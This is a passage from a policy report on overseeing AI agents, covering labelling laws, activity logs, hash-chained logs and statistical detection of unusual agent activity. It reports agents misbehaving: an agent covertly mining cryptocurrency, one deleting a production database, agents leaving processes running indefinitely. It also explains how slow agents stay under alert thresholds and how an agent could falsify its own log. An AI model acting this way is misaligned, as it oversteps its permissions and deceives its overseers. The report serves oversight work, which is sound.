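Bots could also authenticate without a public identity, as the IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) discusses. The draft is at an early stage and says it has not had much security analysis. Anonymity might make it harder to single out a competitor or a dissident, but it could also leave the paint shop with no operator to call about the eleven suspicious orders.

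## Duties to label agent activity

Signatures are voluntary, so an operator that doesn't want websites to recognise its agents can leave their requests unsigned. A law could take away that choice by requiring agents to label their actions as coming from AI.

Some labels are for people, such as a line at the top of an email saying that an AI agent wrote it. Others are for software, such as the header that the clinic's server ignored, and people see these only if the software displays them.

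### The case for mandatory labels

The argument for a legal duty rests on four claims:

1. People and websites have a right to know when software is acting.
2. Agents can label their actions in a way that others can check.
3. Knowing that an agent is involved helps people prevent harm.
4. The benefits outweigh the loss of anonymity.

The right to know is easiest to defend when an agent deals directly with a person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people who know they are dealing with AI can decide how far to trust it. In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan (2025) also worries that people who never deal with the agent may mistake its likes and shares on social media for genuine human opinion, which could affect what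 they believe or even which stocks they buy. Representative Laurel Lee, who sponsors a US bill on hidden bots, similarly complained that website operators are often "left in the dark about who is accessing their systems", according to Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*.

Websites do not normally have a right to know which tools their visitors use. For example, shoppers do not have to tell a shop that their browser filled in their address. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity defended its Comet browser with a similar comparison. *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law* (Masnick, 2026) adds that browsers and privacy tools leave out identifying strings every day.

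Amazon replied that an agent does much more than a traditional browser, which only displays pages. An agent can also make mistakes that autofill cannot, and these may harm other people, as happened to the clinic. That risk is a good reason to label bookings, purchases and messages, but a weaker reason to label requests for public pages, since a website loses little if an agent reads one article without identifying itself.

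Adding a label is technically easy. Chan suggests including a line like "AI_generated: True" in a web request, or letting web pages detect when an agent is moving the cursor. The company that provides the agent would sign the label so others could verify it.

Chan acknowledges that deleting the line is just as easy, and the request will still work without it. A watermark hidden in the request itself would be harder to remove, but most requests are too short to hold one reliably, and changing their format could make them fail. Chan suggests that recipients could refuse anything without a label. For example, people might accept phone calls only if a label showed that they came from a known contact. This would be harder for websites. Human visitors' browsers do not send such labels, so a site that refused all unlabelled requests would also turn those visitors away.

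A duty to label would work best on companies that the authorities can inspect. Chan suggests that a government body could test whether these companies' agents label their actions. Fraudsters would still remove labels, but the duty would cover ordinary commercial products, whose mistakes account for many harmful actions.

Labels could help people deal with those mistakes; the clinic's software, for instance, could use them to limit bookings. Chan also suggests that a label could identify the provider and include a tag for the user without revealing their name. A social network that caught an agent breaking its rules could report the violation and the tag to the provider, which could then stop that user's agents.

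However, a label with only the word "AI" is not very informative. All eleven of the warehouse agent's paint orders could have carried one. Chan expects such labels to become less informative as AI content spreads, and points out that people often click past browser security warnings. A label that names the operator or user is more helpful, but it takes away more anonymity.

### Anonymous agents

Some people have good reasons not to announce their agents. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) gives the examples of journalists, researchers, security testers, lawyers who collect evidence, and archives that save pages before they disappear.

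Suppose a journalist suspects that an online shop charges more in wealthy areas. She has an agent look up the same products from several places. If the agent labels its requests, the shop can defeat the test by showing it the standard prices. Leaving her name off the label would not help, because the shop only needs to know that the visitor is not an ordinary customer. Brown reports that Re:Create, a coalition that opposes mandatory identification, raised this kind of problem in July.

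Ordinary users may also lose out, because a website that can recognise agents can block them. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the dispute by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon may have commercial reasons to block it. Masnick argues that the store's design encourages people to buy more than they came for, and that an agent sent to buy toilet paper will ignore that encouragement.

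The main argument against anonymity is that a website can't tell the journalist from anyone else who hides the same way. Brown cites reporting by Sara Guaglione on companies that collect web content using generic browser names and home internet addresses. A publisher that receives millions of these requests may not know who is copying its articles or why, and may struggle to manage the traffic. If an unlabelled agent causes harm, its victims don't know whom to ask to stop it.

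A law could exempt journalists and researchers, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a website could not tell an exempt agent from one that was breaking the law. A better compromise might be to require labels only when an agent contacts a person or changes something, such as by booking, buying or posting. The journalist could then compare prices and archives could save pages without a label, while the clinic would receive a label with every booking an agent made. This would do little for publishers, because copying an article changes nothing on their sites, though they could still limit how quickly any visitor may request pages. It would also leave Amazon free to block labelled agents that try to buy something.

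### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU already requires some labels. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and three of its paragraphs matter here:

- **Article 50(1)** requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. This label is for people.
- **Article 50(2)** requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. This label is for machines, although providers must also make a detection tool available to people who want to check.
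- **Article 50(4)** requires organisations that use AI to label deepfakes, and some texts on matters of public interest, in a way that people can see.

Providers of systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the maximum is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

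In November 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines, Chan argued that Article 50(2) probably covered agents' web requests and browser actions. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark the "outputs" of systems that generate synthetic content. It does not define outputs, but the Act's definition of an AI system gives examples, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". Buying something online seems to fit that. Chan added that the list is not exhaustive, and that agents often express their actions as text, which Article 50(2) explicitly mentions.

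The Commission took a narrower view in its guidelines, whose content it approved on 20 July 2026. The guidelines exclude actions that people are not meant to perceive directly, such as web requests and browser actions, and machine-to-machine messages that no person sees. An agent that writes an article or makes a picture must still mark it.

Some limit of this kind seems necessary. Chan concedes that his definition of an output would include the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next word, which would be pointless to mark. But the Commission's limit seems to leave out his main example, an agent liking a post, because nobody sees the agent's web request, even though everyone can see the number of likes. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union could still prefer Chan's reading.

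The guidelines set stricter requirements for direct contact with people. Under Article 50(1), an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people must design the agent to identify itself whenever contact is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

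Applied to some common actions, the guidelines appear to lead to these results:

| What the agent does | Notice that a person sees | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the clinic's receptionist to ask for an appointment | Yes, including whom it acts for | Yes, for the text it wrote |
| Books through the clinic's website, which handles the request automatically | Probably not | No |
| Posts a comment and answers people's replies | Yes, including whom it acts for | Yes, unless the text is very short |
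| Likes a post | Probably not | Probably not |
| Exchanges data with another company's agent | No, if no person is involved | No, if no person sees the data |

Article 50 would probably not have helped the receptionist, because the forty mistaken bookings belong in the second row. It would have helped her if the agent had sent her forty emails instead of making forty bookings.

Where a person must see the notice, showing it prominently once before the first interaction is usually enough. A machine-readable mark alone is not enough, nor is a sentence in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant". The guidelines warn that people may stop noticing labels that appear too often, but they also call for reminders where people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing and keep control of it.

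Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Articles 50(2) and 50(4). Chan had proposed wording for it that would have covered requests to web services and any action in a browser. The first draft, which an Italian legal site published as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), included a request for advice on whether agents needed new measures. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, the code's rules for providers cover audio, images, video and text, and the code adds no obligations beyond the Act.

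Chan's idea of verifiable labels has had more success than his idea of labelling actions. Companies that sign the code of practice on AI-generated content agree to use digitally signed metadata along with other marks, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The code offers no such method for AI's direct contact with people, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* leaves providers to choose their own, taking the guidelines into account.

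### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

H.R. 9915, a bill in the US Congress, would go further than Article 50 by covering visits to websites. Lee introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Brown found no later action when he checked on 23 September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), in the text Lee released, defines a bot as any software that visits a website or other online source, whether to copy pages, index them or do something else. The definition explicitly includes AI agents. It also includes "client" and "user agent", technical terms that cover ordinary web browsers, so it could apply to almost any software that opens a web page.

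A stealth bot is a bot that does not disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. It might lack an accurate User-Agent string, for example, or fail to state what it will do with the content of a page. The bill contains two prohibitions:

- Nobody may deploy or direct a stealth bot, or cause someone to deploy one, in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a website's technical or commercial operation.
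- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, could seek up to $53,000 for each violation. State attorneys general could also sue. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment.

The bill requires information in a form that the website's operator can access, which in practice would usually mean a machine-readable label. It does not require anyone to show the label to staff or customers. It also does not require a signature, so a dishonest agent operator could break the law by copying another agent's name, and the website's operator might not find out.

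Journalists and researchers would not always need to identify their bots, because a few price checks are unlikely to burden a shop's servers. The shop might argue that an embarrassing investigation damaged its commercial operation, but the bill refers to how the bot accesses the site, not to what its owner later publishes. The ban on disguise is harder to avoid because it does not depend on any harm. A journalist whose agent uses generative AI and poses as an ordinary shopper might break the law with a single request. The bill has no exemption for journalism or research.

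The same prohibition could affect people who use agents for everyday errands. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents in their index used a user-agent string like Chrome's. A court might have to decide whether the developers intended to make these agents look human or only wanted web pages to display properly.

Most of the bill's backers are publishers. *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, from Lee's office, lists News Corp, The New York Times and Condé Nast, as well as Reddit. In its *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center*, the News/Media Alliance tells publishers that the bill would help them block bad bots and control their content. That aim is legitimate, but it supports the critics' view that websites would use labels to exclude agents as well as for safety.

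In June, New York's legislature passed a narrower bill to protect news organisations from crawlers that hide their identities (TALKERS magazine, *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act Passes*, 2026). In August, civil society groups urged the governor to reject it because they thought it would harm free expression (Alajaji and Noble, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*, 2026).

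### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity under existing hacking law in November 2025 over the Assistant, the part of Comet that can act for the user. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did this without disclosing that it was an AI agent, and against Amazon's terms of service.

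The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while a case continues, against Perplexity. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if customers had given theirs.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Its decision depended on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer, requests pages from Amazon and displays them. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

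The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The CFAA applies to people and companies, and the judges described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person". They found that Perplexity did not gain access merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users of agents criminally liable.

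The EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, called this the right conclusion legally and technically. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, and the case can continue in the district court.

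The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and the facts before them, so it does not give agents a general right to anonymity. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and they might reach a different conclusion about an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts websites from there. Who accesses a website would matter less under H.R. 9915, because the bill covers anyone who deploys or directs a stealth bot, which could include both Perplexity and its users.

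Users may already face some legal risk. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users instead. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It could forbid customers to use unlabelled agents, but to enforce the ban it would have to find out which customers were using them.

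## Activity logs

Labels and signatures describe one action at a time. The clinic's receptionist could have learned from a label that an agent had made a booking, but not what its user had asked for or why it kept making more. To find that out, someone would need an activity log.

### What a log records

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, explains that an agent works in a loop. The model decides on an action, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries it out and gives the model the result. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends keeping the log in the harness, which handles everything the model reads and every action before it happens.

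For the warehouse agent that ordered too much paint, the log might contain:

- **Instructions**, such as "keep two pallets of white paint in stock", and any later corrections
- **Tool calls**, meaning each use of another program or service, such as an order to the paint shop
- **Results**, such as the number of pallets that the stock system reported
- **Hand-offs**, such as a request for a sub-agent to compare prices
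- **Credentials**, meaning which account or key the agent used (but not the secret key itself).

Suppose the stock system updates only overnight. The agent checks the stock, reads "0 pallets", places an order, checks again, still reads "0 pallets", and so orders again. A reader could immediately see why the agent made eleven identical orders if the log included the results of its tool calls, but not if it listed only the calls.

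According to Darinor, ordinary logs tend to omit what the model saw, why it chose a particular tool, and whose authority it was acting under. Saving a copy of the text the model received would supply the first. The second is harder to record, because a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its choice.

Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes a case from November at a company that ran agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers. When something went wrong, the company could not tell from its audit log alone who had done what, or why, and it found a gap in its log settings. Kubernetes lets administrators choose how much to record. One setting records the account name, time and type of each request but not its content, so the log might show that an account changed a program's configuration but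 not the new configuration. If several agents share the account, the log may not distinguish them either.

### Who holds the log

Several parties may have part of the record:

| Holder | What its log can contain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything that passes through the harness | The operator can edit the log or refuse to share it |
| Model provider | Text that went into and came out of the model | The provider may soon delete it |
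| User | Their own requests and approvals | It omits what the agent did afterwards, unless the operator shares that |
| Tool provider or website | The requests that arrived and the replies | It usually omits the user's instructions |
| Outside body, such as an auditor | Copies of the others' records, or codes that reveal changes to them | It depends on what the others send |

According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and keeps none for customers with a zero-retention agreement. An operator that discovers a mistake after six weeks would therefore need to have kept its own copy.

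The tool provider's log is a useful check on the operator's. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that the provider can record a request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it. The paper also recommends storing an agent's records separately from the agent, because the agent's own account of its actions will not convince a third party in a dispute.

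### Following a task across companies

The execution chain is the series of steps from a user's request, through one or more agents and services, to the final result. How easy it is to log the whole chain depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. They conclude that the deploying organisation is less able to apply the controls in each successive situation.

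Whether logging can be required seems to depend on who controls the agents or the place where they interact. A company that runs every agent in a claims department can make them all use one log. Companies that share a marketplace can make logging a condition of entry. On the open internet, an operator can log what its own agent sends and receives, but it can't make a stranger's agent keep records or hand them over.

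Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company may keep a log, but unless the logs are linked, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

Their draft proposes four types of record. If the user had set a limit of €300, the records might contain the following:

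| Type of record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Requests, replies and approvals | The user asks for a flight costing up to €300 |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives another | The user's agent allows the agency's agent to spend up to €300 |
| Action | What an agent did to an outside system | The agency's agent orders a €1,400 ticket from the airline |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | None, because the user never raised the limit |

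These records suggest that the agency's agent was at fault. If the delegation record had left out the limit, the user's agent would be at fault for failing to pass it on. If the agency's agent had ordered an economy ticket, suspicion would shift to the airline.

Every record in the chain would carry a shared trace number and the number of the event that led to it. Agents would pass these numbers on with their requests, for instance in a header, so an auditor could later put the records from all three companies in order.

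The draft's sample records show why the order matters. In one, an agent adds an event to a calendar at 10:00, supposedly with permission to make changes. In another, with the same trace number, the user first approves calendar changes at 10:02. The mismatch is probably an accident of the examples, but in a real case an auditor would want to know how the agent had permission two minutes before the user gave it.

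### The AUDIT session

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the IETF to standardise this kind of record through an effort called AUDIT. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, the May request for a "birds of a feather" session, Kühlewind (2026) argued that existing logs and login systems each capture part of an agent's activity but cannot connect a user's intent to the resulting actions across organisations. Participants in such a session discuss whether a subject needs a working group.

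The request was turned down on 6 July, according to the IETF's history of it, but AUDIT did get a session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the group's scope and charter. It included a talk on the difference between logging and auditing, and three on possible uses: helping consumers, tracking agents that set up cloud computers for businesses, and auditing conversations.

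The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz first proposed in May lists four products: an overall design, common formats for records, additions to existing protocols so that requests can carry the linking information, and advice on using these. It excludes auditing policies, so laws and contracts would still have to determine who must keep records and who may read them.

The proposal relies heavily on OAuth tokens for access to accounts. Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the May announcement, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, passwords for software or other methods instead. This gap is important because many browser agents use websites where their user is already logged in.

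Kühlewind and Birkholz also acknowledge that their design does not deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with companies that all conspire to falsify their records. Nor can it make an agent behave well. Flanagan, who was at the November meeting, thinks the strongest reason to identify agents may be to determine who is liable when something goes wrong, and linked records would work well for that.

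### Prevention and investigation

A log can help prevent harm only if a person or a program reads it while some of the harm can still be prevented. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their use of records as "inherently post-hoc" and leave real-time use outside the scope of their draft.

In the flight example, if the harness recorded the €1,400 order before sending it, a program could compare the order with the €300 limit and block the purchase. If the program read the log a minute after the purchase, it would be too late to stop that purchase, but it could stop the agent from booking an equally expensive return flight. If nobody read the log until the credit card bill arrived, the log could help only with getting a refund and fixing the agent.

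A log of completed actions is always too late to stop a single irreversible action, so the harness has to record what the agent is about to do and wait for a check. For a long series of small actions, reading the log between them can be enough. A program that compared each new paint order with the previous ones could have held the second order, but a manager who read the log every evening would have found all eleven already placed.

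The reader also needs the right part of the record. If the airline does not know about the €300 limit, it has no reason to question an order for a business-class ticket. The agency's agent could present that limit with its order, perhaps inside its token, so that the airline's software could refuse the sale without reading a log.

Logs are useful even when people read them only after an incident. Investigators used logs to reconstruct an intrusion in July 2026, and a good record can show what else an agent damaged, which passwords need changing and whom to warn. An operator who acts on what the logs show can also prevent the next incident.

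### Tamper-evident logs

An operator that might have to pay for an agent's mistake has a reason to alter the log. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, changing one letter gives a completely different code, and finding two texts with the same code is practically impossible.

The code for each entry is computed from the entry's text together with the previous entry's code:

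code 3 = hash(text 3 + code 2)

Here is a chain for an agent that was supposed to delete expired contracts. The codes are invented and shortened. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces codes of 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 User asks agent to delete expired contracts | None | 3fa2 |
| 2 | 09:01 Agent deletes 40 files from "Current" | 3fa2 | 7c1e |
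| 3 | 09:02 Agent reports that it has finished | 7c1e | 52b8 |

Suppose the operator later changes "Current" to "Expired" in entry 2. Anyone who recomputes that entry's code will get, say, e905 instead of 7c1e. The operator could replace the code in entry 2, but entry 3 would still contain 7c1e. If the operator changes entry 3 to match, its code changes too, perhaps to 0d6a.

The altered chain is consistent, so nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But if a customer or an auditor had received the final code, 52b8, at 09:02, they would see that it no longer matches. They could also tell if the operator had deleted entry 3. The protection therefore depends on sending codes to someone else promptly. An operator that sends them once a day can rewrite the current day's entries without anyone noticing.

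*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool that applies this method to agents. The company selling the agent runs the log, and its customers can verify it. Zorz writes that the vendor cannot edit the log. The tool's own page (bkuan001, *halo-record*) calls it "tamper-evident", which is more accurate because a hash chain helps others detect edits but does not prevent them.

A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If the harness had recorded "Expired" at 09:01 while the agent was deleting files from "Current", every code would still match. An agent that can write to its own log could falsify it this way, or leave an action out. The best check is an independent record, such as the file server's list of deletions.

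Kühlewind and Birkholz combine two forms of evidence. A transparency log, which nobody can alter unnoticed, shows that a record existed at a certain time. Attestation provides evidence of which software produced the record, and with what settings. This makes it harder to substitute a logging program that falsifies records, but approved software can still contain mistakes.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

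The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These rules would not usually cover an agent that orders paint or books appointments.

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.
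- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to do the same. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

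Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, so it does not specify whether an agent's log must include every tool call or hand-off. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under a company's control, so they do not require the company to obtain records from others in the chain. The duty to monitor is the most likely to prevent harm, but a deployer could probably meet it without having anyone read the log continuously.

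### Privacy and volume

The details that make a log useful also make it sensitive. Instructions to an agent can include medical problems, business secrets and other people's messages. The trace numbers that link records can also reveal which services someone's agents used, which other agents took part and roughly how large the task was. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that companies already use similar data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it to study their targets.

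One remedy is to put only the hash of a conversation in the shared log and keep the text elsewhere. The company can then delete the text after a few months without breaking the chain. A hash may not hide a short message, since anyone can compute the hash of "yes" and compare it with the one in the log. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing prevents this. The entry still reveals that an interaction took place and when, as the draft points out.

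As with agent IDs, each service could receive a different number. The draft also suggests replacing the list of earlier participants with a code that only the originating company can interpret. In the flight example, the airline would not learn who the user was, but an auditor would need help from the agency or the user's operator to connect the records.

Volume is a problem for readers more than for budgets. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes of text, or about 800 words. Recording only the new text would take 1 megabyte. Saving everything the model saw at every step would take about 100 megabytes, because each copy repeats all the earlier text:

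5 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 100,500 KB

Amazon's CloudWatch service has charged $0.50 per gigabyte to take in logs in its main US region. At that price, a company running 1,000 of these tasks a day would pay about $50 a day for the full copies, or 50 cents for the new text alone.

Reading the logs takes much more time. Even the shorter version of one task's log is 160,000 words long, which would take a person about 11 hours to read. Software can pick out the entries that seem to need attention, but people may start to ignore it if it picks out too many. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents' messages to one another may drift into forms that people cannot understand, in which case someone who read the whole log might still not learn much from it.

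## Activity footprints and rate limits

Counting the entries in a log is much easier than reading them. If an agent usually deletes 20 files a day and has deleted 1,500 this morning, a program can raise an alert without understanding what the agent is trying to do. Activity footprints like this one can take several forms:

| Footprint | Who can usually measure it | What might stand out |
|---|---|---|
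| Requests | The website that receives them | Forty bookings from one visitor |
| Spending | The user, the bank or the seller | Eleven orders for the same paint |
| Computing use | The operator, or the company that rents out the computers | Processors that are busy all night with no work scheduled |
| New accounts | The service where someone opens them | Hundreds of sign-ups in an hour |
| Changed files | Whoever runs the file system | A folder that loses 50 files a minute |

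An activity footprint can reveal an agent that has no identifier or label, because the agent still has to send requests and use a processor.

One example is ROME, an agent described in *Let It Flow* (2025) by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The footprint was a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, which a firewall flagged. The team first suspected a misconfigured firewall or an outside attacker, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The alerts kept returning but didn't show who was responsible. The team found out only by comparing the alert times with its logs of the agent's actions.

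### Thresholds and running totals

Suppose a service normally gets 100 requests an hour, give or take about 10, and its software alerts staff when an hour's count reaches 150. If an agent starts sending 200 extra requests an hour, the count rises to about 300 and the alert goes off within the first hour.

A second agent adds only 20 requests an hour, so the count averages 120. The chance that it reaches 150 in any given hour is about 1 in 740, assuming the hourly counts are independent and follow a bell curve. In 30 days the agent takes 20 × 24 × 30 = 14,400 actions. The chance of at least one alert in that time is 62%, but the agent may have taken thousands of actions before the first one, and staff could easily dismiss a single count of 151 as chance.

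A better method is to add up the small excesses. Every hour, the software subtracts 110 from the number of requests and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + requests this hour − 110)

In normal conditions this takes about 10 off the total each hour, so it stays near zero. With the second agent at work, the total grows by about 10 an hour. Here is how an alert at 50 might come about:

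| Hour | Requests | Requests − 110 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | 104 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | 117 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 126 | 16 | 23 |
| 3 | 108 | −2 | 21 |
| 4 | 123 | 13 | 34 |
| 5 | 115 | 5 | 39 |
| 6 | 131 | 21 | 60 (alert) |

No single hour came close to 150. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The 110 is halfway between the normal 100 and the 120 that the service wants to detect. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, that this midpoint is the best choice for an increase of that size.

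Any such rule trades delay against false alarms. These are approximate averages for the example:

| Rule for an alert | Time to catch 20 extra requests an hour | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Count reaches 150 | 31 days | 400 years |
| Count reaches 130 | 6 hours | 1 month |
| Count reaches 120 | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Running total reaches 50 | 6 hours | 13 years |
| Running total reaches 25 | 3 hours | 1 month |

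If the service can accept one false alarm a month, the running total detects the agent in half the time a simple threshold takes. Raising the alert level from 25 to 50 delays detection by three hours, or about 60 of the agent's actions, but makes false alarms roughly 150 times rarer. A service that keeps a separate total for each of 1,000 customers would get six or seven false alarms a month at the higher level, compared with about 1,000 at the lower level, which its staff might soon ignore.

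An agent that added only 5 requests an hour would still take about 39 days to set off an alert at 50. If the service subtracted 102.5 instead of 110 and set the alert at 80, it would catch this agent in about 29 hours, with one false alarm a month, but would take about 5 hours instead of 3 to catch the agent that adds 20. The service could also run both totals side by side.

Most websites are busier by day than by night, so the software should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that what is normal at one moment in a stream of interactions with AI may depend on what came before. For a new agent, the software could start with the request rate its operator declared. It often helps to count requests in smaller groups, such as by account. Twenty requests an hour are hard to see among 100 others,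 but they are obvious if they all come from one normally idle account.

Researchers have begun to use running totals to monitor AI systems. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies them to measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tests a related method for finding where made-up content begins in AI-generated text. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that accumulated evidence took 11–13 tokens (words or parts of words) to raise the alarm, while one that judged each token separately took 31. These figures exclude errors that the detectors missed. The faster detector had also learned its own way to score the text, so accumulation may not explain the whole improvement.

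### Fast and slow agents

Speed makes an agent easier to notice but leaves less time to stop it. Suppose three agents each set out to take 14,400 harmful actions, and the service counts requests as they arrive:

| Speed | Time to finish | First alert | Time left to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 an hour | 30 days | About 6 hours (running total) | Almost 30 days |
| 200 an hour | 3 days | Within an hour | Almost 3 days |
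| 240 a second | 1 minute | Within a second | About 59 seconds |

The fastest agent gives by far the clearest signal, but it will have finished before most people could open the alert, so only software can respond in time. *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System* (2026) reports a test of software that detects ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. The software recognised three kinds of ransomware that were absent from its training data within 24 to 28 milliseconds, after they had processed at most 20 kilobytes of data.

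Some harmful actions leave almost no footprint. A coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds with a single call to the firm that hosted the data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A program counting deletions would have counted only one. The host did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same place as the live data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage at PocketOS.

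### Loops that ran on

Agents can also keep working long after anyone needs them to, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues found in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they gave six agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and invited 20 researchers to test them for two weeks. In several cases an agent started something without a clear end:

| What happened | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
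|---|---|---|
| Two agents answered each other's messages | About an hour | The agents, which ended it themselves |
| An agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin | About 6 minutes | A second agent, which did not step in; the first then worked it out |
| An agent started two scripts to monitor a file | No end set | The agent, which listed the risks when a researcher asked but left the scripts running |
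| An agent set up a job to check for messages | No end set | Nobody, in the authors' account |
| Large emails filled up a mail server | Ten emails | The owner, who was measuring storage for the test |

The agents did not warn the owner that his storage was filling up. In another case, an agent kept replying to emails it had already answered, because its instructions did not specify when to stop.

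The first of these loops shows how hard it can be to establish even basic facts afterwards. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (23 February 2026) reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens before the owner intervened. The authors now give its length as about an hour, and have been checking the paper against the agents' logs and collecting corrections on its *Suggestions* page. The length makes a big difference to the footprint, because 60,000 tokens over nine days is fewer than 300 an hour, which few owners would notice, while the same number in one hour is 1,000 a minute.

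People can also see a loop where there is none. Before the experiment, an owner saw two agents replying to each other without pause, panicked and took one of them down. It later emerged that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

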